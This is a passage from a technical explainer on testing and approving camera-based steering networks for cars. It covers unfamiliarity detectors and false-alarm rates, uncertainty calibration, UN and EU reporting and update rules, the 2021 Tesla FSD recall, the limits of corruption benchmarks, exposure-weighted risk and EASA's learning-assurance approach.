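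Three steering networks, including DAVE-2, then drove 72 simulations at up to 48 km/h, most of them in darkness, rain, snow or fog that came and went over a minute. An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The team also tested DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures distance in a feature space. It uses a network to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its content, then measures how far the list for a new image is from those for the training images.

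| Method and share of normal errors above the threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Network that predicts each frame from earlier ones, 5% | 10% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| DeepRoad, 1% | 21% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

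The study's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detailed results give a rate of 4.6%. In changed conditions, only 28% of the autoencoder's alarms at the 5% setting came before a failure. Some of the other alarms were reasonable because the weather was unfamiliar, even though the car happened not to fail.

DeepRoad did much worse, although Stocco and colleagues had to reimplement it because its code was not available. DeepRoad takes its numbers from a classifier of everyday photographs. Signals from inside the steering network might be more relevant, but they are not reliable either. Zhong and colleagues built a detector on such signals, and it missed most of the fragile images for two of their three steering networks.

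The warning time looks encouraging, since predictions were nearly as good six seconds before a failure as shortly before it. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the bad weather on their tracks built up gradually. A tar seam that resembles a lane line appears without that build-up. They also analysed recordings and left letting an alarm slow or stop the car for later work, so the study does not show that the alarms would have prevented any crashes.

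A more basic weakness is that reconstruction error measures how unusual the image is, not whether the steering is wrong. A field of sunflowers beside the road may produce a large error without affecting the car's path. The tar seam covers few pixels and looks much like ordinary road, so the error may hardly change while the car follows the seam into the verge. *DeepGuard* (2021), another autoencoder-based monitor for steering networks, also relies on the error being higher in unexpected driving conditions.

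### Disagreement and uncertainty

Other methods check the steering output. Engineers can train, say, five networks for the same task, each with different random starting values or a different part of the data. On familiar roads, their paths should nearly coincide. If two lead a metre further left than the rest, the car has a reason to slow down. Five networks need more computing power than one, and networks trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes, so all five may follow the tar.

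A less computationally demanding version compares several outputs of a single network, with random parts switched off each time. Aich and colleagues used this to find uncertain frames when scoring recorded driving, but not to issue warnings.

A network can also output a margin with its path, such as 0.15 metres on either side. The margins are calibrated at 95% if they contain the true lane centre 95% of the time. Engineers check this on recordings with a surveyed lane centre and widen the margins until they reach that share. The system can then hand over control when the path error could exceed the 0.4 metres allowed in the earlier lane-keeping example.

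The overall share of stretches in which the margins contain the lane centre may be misleading. Suppose they contain it in 97% of 9,500 dry stretches but only 60% of 500 wet ones. The overall share is just over 95%, so the margins meet a 95% target even though they fail in 40% of wet stretches. Engineers should therefore check calibration separately for each condition. Even then, the result does not extend to conditions missing from the recordings, which an unfamiliarity detector is meant to identify.

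### How a rare false alarm becomes a frequent one

With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the stricter autoencoder setting would produce 2.4 false alarms an hour, because an hour contains 1,200 three-second windows. The looser setting, at 4.6%, would produce about 55. If the steering failed once in 100 hours, the stricter setting would give 240 false alarms in that time and have a 56% chance of catching the failure. Only about one alarm in 430 would be genuine, and most drivers would soon stop taking the warning seriously.

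Error rates look even better when given per frame. At 20 frames a second, an hour has 72,000 frames, so a detector that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 does so about seven times an hour. If these errors are isolated, the driver gets seven interruptions an hour. If they come in runs of 20, because a strange shadow stays in view for a second, the driver gets one interruption about every three hours. The system could wait for ten flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. This would prevent alarms from isolated errors but not from shadows, and it would delay every alarm by half a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres.

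The detector could raise a false alarm in only one of every 12,000 three-second windows if the limit were one in ten hours. Stocco and colleagues report that below their 1% setting, detections and false alarms both fell almost to zero, which made the predictor useless. Their normal runs were also on the tracks used for training, so unfamiliar scenery on customers' roads would probably cause more false alarms.

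Such a detector is better suited to choosing which recordings a car sends to its manufacturer. Two or three unnecessary clips an hour use some storage and data, and an engineer may find the orange lane lines among the recordings.

### After the alarm

Regulation 171, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires a Level 2 system to warn the driver in good time when it detects that it is approaching a boundary where its assistance ends. If a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking at the boundary while the driver is not steering, the system must keep assisting as far as it can and give a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration.

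A Level 3 driver may be reading when the alarm sounds. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre, so a warning six seconds before a steering failure is too late for a normal handover. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that an ADS should bring itself to a safe state when there is too little time to hand over (GlobalAutoRegs). China's standard for Levels 3 and 4, which extends from new vehicle types to all types in July 2028, requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the user fails to take over (GlobalAutoRegs).

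A vehicle with no driver has to carry out this manoeuvre itself. UN negotiators have begun to call it a "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", as in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026). Stopping is not always the safest response, because a stationary car in a foggy motorway lane is a hazard. If the alarm concerns something unfamiliar inside the ODD, the vehicle can start by slowing down. For a constant steering error, halving the speed doubles the time before the car reaches the lane line, from 1.9 seconds at 100 km/h to 3.8 seconds at 50 km/h in the earlier example.

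The UN texts leave open some questions about the period after a stop. A British paper of September 2026 asks when the vehicle should deactivate a feature after such a stop, and what it should record once it has left its ODD.

### New roads and ageing cameras

A vehicle's surroundings will change even if its software stays the same. A road authority may introduce a new type of marking, or a city may repaint its bus lanes. A manufacturer can detect such changes by mapping where drivers correct the steering. If drivers make ten corrections in a week at a bend that had none in the previous year, the manufacturer has reason to look at the camera images from that bend.

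A camera's images can deteriorate gradually as grit scratches the windscreen or the lens clouds, and they can also change when a repair shop fits glass of a different quality. Regulation 171's definition of detection range takes account of sensor deterioration over the vehicle's lifetime, so a range measured only on new cameras does not meet it. The manufacturer could test artificially aged cameras or compare cars in service. If one car's images of a bridge are blurrier than those from 50 other cars that crossed it the same afternoon, the cause is probably its camera or windscreen.

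An unfamiliarity detector that keeps adjusting to recent images would be bad at detecting a clouding lens, because each day's images differ very little from the previous day's. The detector needs a fixed reference, but then a change of camera supplier may cause alarms in every car with the new part, so engineers must recalibrate the detector before production starts.

Regular vehicle inspections will not fill the gap soon. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* notes that they were not designed for such complex systems, and describes safety assessment of assisted and automated driving in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". CERTAIN, a project funded by the European Commission, is developing an assessment system based on operating data.

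### What manufacturers must report

Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-critical occurrence must notify the approval authority as soon as practical. Such an occurrence is a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, or that sets off an airbag or similar protection, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system played a part and, if it probably did, informs the authority of any remedy it plans. If a remedy is necessary, the authority tells all other approval authorities.

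At least once a year, the manufacturer also reports:

- safety-critical occurrences that it knows about
- the number of vehicles with the system, and the distance they have driven with it active or ready
- how often the system responded to an unavailable driver
- how often the system switched itself off, with separate counts for failures and for crossed boundaries
- the share of the distance driven with the speed set above the limit that the system had detected

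If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must distinguish between the versions.

The count of crossed boundaries includes only those the system detected, so it omits fog that the system missed. It also omits swerves that the driver corrected. If the count doubles after an update, there may have been more fog, or the new version may be better at detecting fog or more prone to false alarms. The authority and the manufacturer can agree on additional data, and the most useful addition would be driver corrections by weather and software version.

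Crash counts alone will rarely expose a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives five million kilometres in the six months after an update. At the rate used earlier for German traffic, one injury crash per 2.5 million kilometres, it would have two such crashes on average. If the update doubled the rate, the average would be four, but a fleet with the old rate would have four or more about one time in seven. The manufacturer may also not know of every crash, as NHTSA suspects in its investigation of Tesla crashes in reduced visibility.

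For ADS, the UN rules require the manufacturer to monitor operations, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use the findings to improve its hazard analysis (Sidley). Negotiators are still working out the details for UN Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Change to the explanation on reportable occurrences* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to clarify in the guidance how reports, analysis and system updates are linked, without implying an obligation.

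A manufacturer must report when an ADS needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed, but SAE has pointed out a gap in this requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), the text does not require a report under this heading if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A robotaxi that detects fog and stops just beyond a blind bend would therefore count as a success. Such stops most need reporting where detectors raise many false alarms.

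### When an update needs a new assessment

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified update management system and must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each update, it has to identify the vehicles concerned, assess whether the update affects any approved system, and keep records. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state. These rules govern the process of updating, so a new steering network can be installed correctly and still steer worse than the old one.

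The rules for the function itself determine whether anyone outside the company tests the new network. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification of the vehicle type. The authority can treat the change as a revision of the documents, extend the approval without more tests, demand tests before extending it, or require a new approval.

The difficulty is deciding which changes modify the type. Vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as "the system characteristics and design". Retraining a network changes the parameters that determine where the car goes, but a manufacturer could argue that the system's characteristics and design are unchanged if the cameras and network structure stay the same. An authority would be wise to agree in advance that any retrained steering network counts as a modification, and to fix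 how much testing each kind of change requires.

Repeating the complete test programme after every monthly release would be unaffordable, but rerunning the network on all stored recordings is cheap. The team can also repeat a sample of the paired simulator and road passes, along with the track tests that the old version passed by the smallest margins. The team must also check the unfamiliarity detector, since an autoencoder trained on the old images may keep raising alarms about orange lines that the new network handles well.

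### A better average with a new failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team runs an old and a new version of a steering network on the same 10,000 recorded stretches and counts those in which the path error exceeds the limit:

| Conditions | Stretches | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | 100 | 1 | 12 |
| All others | 9,900 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 61 | 42 |

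The new version has almost a third fewer failures overall than the old one but fails 12 times as often in low sun on wet roads. It would pass a release rule based on total failures but not one with a limit for each condition, if the stretches of road were labelled by sun and road surface. Without labels, the team can list the stretches that the old version passed and the new one failed, then look for what they have in common.

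A team that trains 20 candidates a year, tests them on the same recordings and always releases the one with the best score will gradually favour networks that suit those 10,000 stretches. Some of the test recordings should therefore be new each time.

In October 2021 Tesla introduced a new failure with an over-the-air update to Full Self-Driving, then a driver assistance system on trial with selected customers. Within hours of the release of version 10.3, drivers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, communication between two chips could fail when a car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks that process the video then ran less consistently and could misestimate the speeds of other vehicles. Tesla returned cars to the previous version or switched off the affected functions, released a corrected version within about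 two days, and recalled 11,704 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

Running the new networks on stored recordings would probably not have revealed this fault, because it depended on what the car had been doing before the drive. Repeating the test on complete cars, including some just woken from standby, would have been more likely to reveal it.

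## Where robustness benchmarks fall short of approval evidence

Tesla's 2021 fault appeared only in complete cars that had just woken from standby. A corruption benchmark tests only a network on a set of altered images, while a safety case makes claims about the vehicle, such as that it keeps its lane in fog with visibility down to 100 metres.

### What the claim needs

The claim is incomplete without a speed, because the car must also be able to stop within the distance it can see. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for fog, 100 metres is enough from about 97 km/h. Suppose the manufacturer settles on motorways at up to 90 km/h. It then needs:

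- path errors on recordings from the production camera, in fog that an instrument measured at 100 metres, on roads that the training data do not contain
- runs in which the network steers, both on real roads and in a simulator that the team has compared with them
- results for fog combined with darkness, worn paint, bends and a wet windscreen
- evidence that the car notices when visibility drops below 100 metres, and stays in its lane until it has handed over or stopped
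- an estimate of how many hours customers drive in such fog
- a rule for which of these tests the team repeats after an update

A corruption benchmark helps mainly with testing on recordings. It shows how quickly the path error grows as contrast falls, and it takes one night of computing. A network that does badly on it need not go to a test track. The manufacturer has to get the rest of the approval evidence elsewhere. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which builds on the AMLAS method, notes that a safety argument for a learned component is meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context.

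| | Typical corruption benchmark | Claim about fog at 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Error per image or short clip | Lane departures per hour or kilometre |
| Severity | Levels 1 to 5 | Visibility in metres |
| Frequency | Every corruption counts equally | Hours of fog where customers drive |
| Summary | Average over corruptions and levels | Result at 100 metres, including the worst plausible combinations |
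| Independence | Thousands of frames from a few roads | Many separate roads and days |
| Object tested | One network on a laboratory computer | Camera, windscreen, network, steering, and the driver or fallback |
| Test data | Public | Partly unknown to the developer |
| Conditions | Fixed list, usually one at a time | The whole ODD and its boundaries |

Treating frames as independent distorts the numbers most. For each corruption, the DRIVE-C dataset has ten 128-frame clips at five severities, or 6,400 frames. If a steering network handled every fog frame, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.05% per frame by the rule of three. But the frames show only ten stretches of road, for which the bound is about 25%, as calculated earlier, or more than 500 times as high.

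Benchmark results also depend on the camera. Aher filmed DRIVE-C with an action camera that has a 155° field of view. A steering network trained on images from a narrower lens would face a distribution shift on this footage even without added fog. Under the EU rules for ADS, the manufacturer must describe where each sensor sits, what surrounds it and how much its mounting angle may vary, and must notify the authority of changes. A score obtained with a different camera is weak evidence of how a sensor installed to that description will perform.

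Testing corruptions in combination quickly becomes unmanageable. The 12 corruptions in DRIVE-C form 66 pairs, and with five severities for each corruption, that makes 1,650 versions of every clip, compared with 60 now. Aher acknowledges that real degradations often occur together, such as rain and droplets on the lens, and suggests using the published scripts to combine them, but testers would still have to determine which of the 1,650 versions represent conditions that occur on roads.

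### Weighting conditions by exposure

A vehicle's total risk is the sum, over all conditions, of the share of driving time in that condition multiplied by the failure rate in it:

total risk = Σ (exposure × failure rate)

Suppose that a failure is a lane departure that nobody corrects. In this invented example, 95% of driving hours are clear, with 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and 5% are foggy, with 10⁻⁵:

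0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

Fog accounts for 84% of the total, although the car spends only one hour in 20 driving in it. An unweighted average of the two rates is 5.05 × 10⁻⁶, about 8.5 times the correct total.

An unweighted score can also favour the wrong network. Suppose the team has two candidate updates. One cuts the failure rate in clear weather to a tenth and changes nothing in fog. The other halves the rate in fog and changes nothing in clear weather. A score built like the mean corruption error averages the failure rates relative to the old network's:

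| | Clear, relative to old | Fog, relative to old | Average score (lower is better) | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better in clear weather | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Better in fog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.45 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the team chose by score, it would release the network that is better in clear weather, even though that network would have almost 50% more failures on the road than the other.

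A very rare condition can add more risk than clear weather and fog combined. If low sun on a wet road makes up one hour in 1,000 and the failure rate there is 10⁻³ per hour, it adds 10⁻⁶ per hour to the average failure rate. A benchmark without reflected sun would then leave out almost two thirds of the risk.

The calculation depends on where the cars drive. In a valley where 15% of hours are foggy, the total in the two-condition example rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, 2.7 times as much, with the same software. Weather stations provide a first estimate of exposure to fog, but people postpone trips in fog, and some switch the assistance off. Fleet records are better if the car can recognise fog. A car that misses half of the fog records half the exposure, and failures in the missed fog are recorded as clear-weather failures.

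The failure rates are harder to obtain than the exposures. By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs 300,000 foggy hours without a failure to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. If it cannot choose the weather, it has to drive six million hours to collect that many foggy ones. This is why simulation and corrupted images are attractive, despite their defects.

The arithmetic also suggests a different remedy. If the system recognises fog in nine hours out of ten and hands over safely, it steers in only 0.5% of all hours with the higher failure rate. Its own failures fall to 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of travel, a quarter of the original figure, without any improvement in how it steers in fog. (The driver still has to get home, and the driver's own risk in fog belongs in any comparison with manual driving.)

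European law guards against an overall average hiding poor performance in one condition. Under Annex III of Regulation 2022/1426, a fully automated vehicle must not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. If human drivers had 7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour in clear weather, 2 × 10⁻⁶ in fog and 7.65 × 10⁻⁷ overall (invented figures), the example system, at 5.95 × 10⁻⁷, would be better overall but five times worse in fog. It would meet the overall criterion but fail the one for fog, provided the manufacturer had listed fog as a separate scenario. If the manufacturer grouped fog, rain and drizzle under "reduced visibility", the many hours of drizzle could again hide the poor performance in fog.

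### Who judges the evidence

Someone at the authority, or at the test organisation that works for it (its technical service), has to notice such problems. The European rules require adequate robustness but set no metric, and UN Regulation 185 lets the manufacturer choose the coverage metrics, so the result depends on the assessor's judgement.

Regulation 2022/1426 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and to make the link with cybersecurity, but it does not list machine learning among the required competences (EUR-Lex). In March 2026 the European Commission rewrote a point about suppliers in the same part of the annex but did not change the competence clause.

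A manufacturer might report that its network's path error stays below 0.4 metres in 99.9% of 50,000 fog images. An assessor trained in functional safety would check that the limit follows from the hazard analysis, that the team completed the test plan and that the right people signed it. All of this could be in order even if the team split its images at random, so that nearly every test image had a near copy in the training data. The 99.9% would then be almost worthless. The assessor could find this out by asking how the team divided its recordings, but would have to know that the question matters.

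Regulators have raised this problem. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) reports that Britain's representative told the UN forum for vehicle regulations that several UN regulations, including 79 and 171, require a functional safety assessment, but that UNECE has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. According to the formal proposal for a working group, summarised in UNECE's *AI* (2025), manufacturers were already presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, and authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes".

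Governments disagreed about the remedy. Canada wanted the group to focus on helping authorities audit such systems. The Netherlands pointed to the audits in the UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates as a useful precedent. The United States thought it was too early for a full UN framework for AI while the technology was still developing, and preferred an inventory of existing standards. The car makers' association OICA did not want new requirements on top of existing AI laws. In March 2026, when the group was a year old, Sweden's representative said that in the longer run it still needed to become clear how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

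General AI laws do not fill the gap either. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act applies only indirectly to systems that are part of a vehicle's type approval, and that no vehicle regulation deals specifically with AI software.

An authority that tests the car itself can see whether a tyre crosses a line without understanding the neural network that steers it. This works well for the conditions that the authority tests. But it will rarely have fog with exactly 100 metres of visibility on the day, and for untested conditions within the ODD the European rules let the manufacturer demonstrate safe control by other means. Under Regulation 171, an authority that checks the functions a manufacturer has declared even follows the manufacturer's own test procedures, unless the regulation contains its own. In both cases the assessor is judging the manufacturer's tests, which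 for a steering network means judging its data.

Some authorities have data experts on staff, such as those who reviewed Tesla's statistics for RDW. A small authority that approves one such system a year can hardly employ such experts full time, and sharing them between countries would be cheaper.

Guidance is coming, but it has limits. The European Commission's interpretation documents for Regulation 2022/1426 are not meant to add or change requirements, according to slides from DG GROW, the department that handles vehicle approval. Assessors can use them to decide what to ask, but the documents cannot introduce a pass mark for fog. In July 2026 the chairs of the UN working group on AI offered to help rework its draft reference document because of structural shortcomings, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Working documents are due 12 weeks before the June 2027 session, so the text must be ready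 by about March.

### How aviation approaches the same problem

In development assurance, the process used for aircraft software, engineers write requirements, trace the code back to them and test each one, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This process does not work for a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Slides on NASA's document server list among the obstacles a lack of guarantees that a system is robust and has no "unintended function", and note that existing methods are not adapted to machine learning.

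The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its approach, which it calls learning assurance, in its *Concept Paper*. The second issue covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). These are EASA's own levels, not the SAE levels for cars, and an unsupervised robotaxi would be beyond Level 2 on EASA's scale.

Traditional development follows a V, down from the requirements to the code and up again through the tests. EASA puts a second V for learning in the middle, which makes a W. For the fog claim, a developer would work through it roughly like this:

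1. Define the ODD of the network itself, separately from that of the vehicle. It includes visibility down to 100 metres, but also the range of camera angles and exposure times.
2. Collect data and show that they are complete and representative for that ODD. Ten thousand images from one foggy morning would not do.
3. Train the network, then verify it on data that the training did not use. This includes its stability, meaning that small changes in the image cause only small changes in the path, and its behaviour in adverse conditions.
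4. Convert the network for the computer on board and verify it again.
5. Check the result against the original requirements, together with the rest of the system.

Robustness results appear in the third and fourth steps, after the developer has to state which conditions the data represent, so a score without an operational design domain (ODD) could not be used.

Much of this resembles ISO/PAS 8800. The main difference is that EASA, which wrote this guidance, also certifies aircraft, so the examiner and the applicant work from the same text. A car manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800 may find that its approval authority wants something else.

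EASA also classifies AI systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to the safety impact, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. By that logic, a network whose steering a driver can easily overpower would need less evidence than the same network in a car without a driver.

In aviation, too, an applicant knows that it must show robustness but still has to choose the test. EASA named several areas in which it needed research to find practical ways of meeting its own objectives, and its *MLEAP Final Report* comes from a project set up to recommend methods and tools for them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework still gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the network.

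The closest case to a steering network is *CoDANN II*, a joint study by EASA and the company Daedalean of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. It covers unfamiliar images, uncertainty estimates, and the conventional tracking software that receives the network's detections. The tracking matters because a missed detection in one frame is harmless if the software can still locate the other aircraft. A steering network needs the same analysis to show how errors in individual frames lead to lane departures.

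EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its notice of proposed amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. The notice dates from November 2025, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the different areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

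Road regulators cannot simply copy aviation's approach. An aircraft type stays in service for decades with few changes, and trained pilots fly it, while a car manufacturer may retrain its network every month and sell the car to anyone with a licence. But road regulators could easily adopt aviation's practice of setting fog limits in metres of visibility, rather than in benchmark levels such as "severity 3". Airports measure runway visual range with instruments beside the runway, and a standard Category I instrument landing requires at least 550 metres.

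### What a standard robustness test could look like

**Fixed public tests.** Aher hopes that DRIVE-C will do for automotive cameras what ImageNet-C did for image classification. If every manufacturer ran the same images, an authority could compare systems quickly, and outsiders could check the figures. But public test data soon lose their value, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good networks on the same 100 foggy stretches of road, and each network would handle 90% of all such stretches. By chance alone, the best will score about 95%, and the team will report that score. DRIVE-C also lacks tunnels, roadworks and motorway slip roads. Such a test can serve as a first filter, but a good result should carry much less weight than a bad one, which needs an explanation.

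The UN lets developers choose the metrics for ADS. Its global regulation states requirements in words, for example that the driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", as Sidley notes. This rule can apply to any vehicle, and each manufacturer can derive limits that fit its own design.

The drawback, as with the two robotaxi companies mentioned earlier, is that nobody can compare the results. Foretellix quotes a clause of Regulation 185 under which assessors examine whether the tests are suitable in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance". These criteria are sensible, but two assessors can apply them differently.

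**Common physical quantities.** The most promising option, suggested above for ISO/PAS 8800, is for the authority to set the test conditions but not the pass mark. The authority would name the quantities and a few values, such as visibility of 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres, the height of the sun and the depth of water on the road. Each manufacturer would choose how to produce these conditions and set its own pass mark, but all would report the same results, including the smallest distance between tyre and line, the number of independent stretches of road and the failures at each value.

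Regulators already treat tyres in much this way. In the UN wet-grip test, engineers wet the track to a depth of about a millimetre and compare each tyre with a standard reference tyre to cancel out differences between tracks and days. A fog test could use a reference camera and a printed panel at a known distance to check visibility.

Physical units would also let people outside the company do the exposure calculation. A weather service can say how often visibility in a region falls below 100 metres. Finland could weight the same test results for snow, and Portugal could weight them for low sun.

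There are two objections. The first is that testing in measured fog is expensive, so most results would come from simulation and depend on its credibility. The second is that many dangerous images, such as those of tar seams and yellow roadworks lines, cannot be graded on a physical scale. For these, an authority would have to collect recordings and keep them from manufacturers. It would need new ones every year, because a company whose network fails on a recording will reasonably ask to see it.
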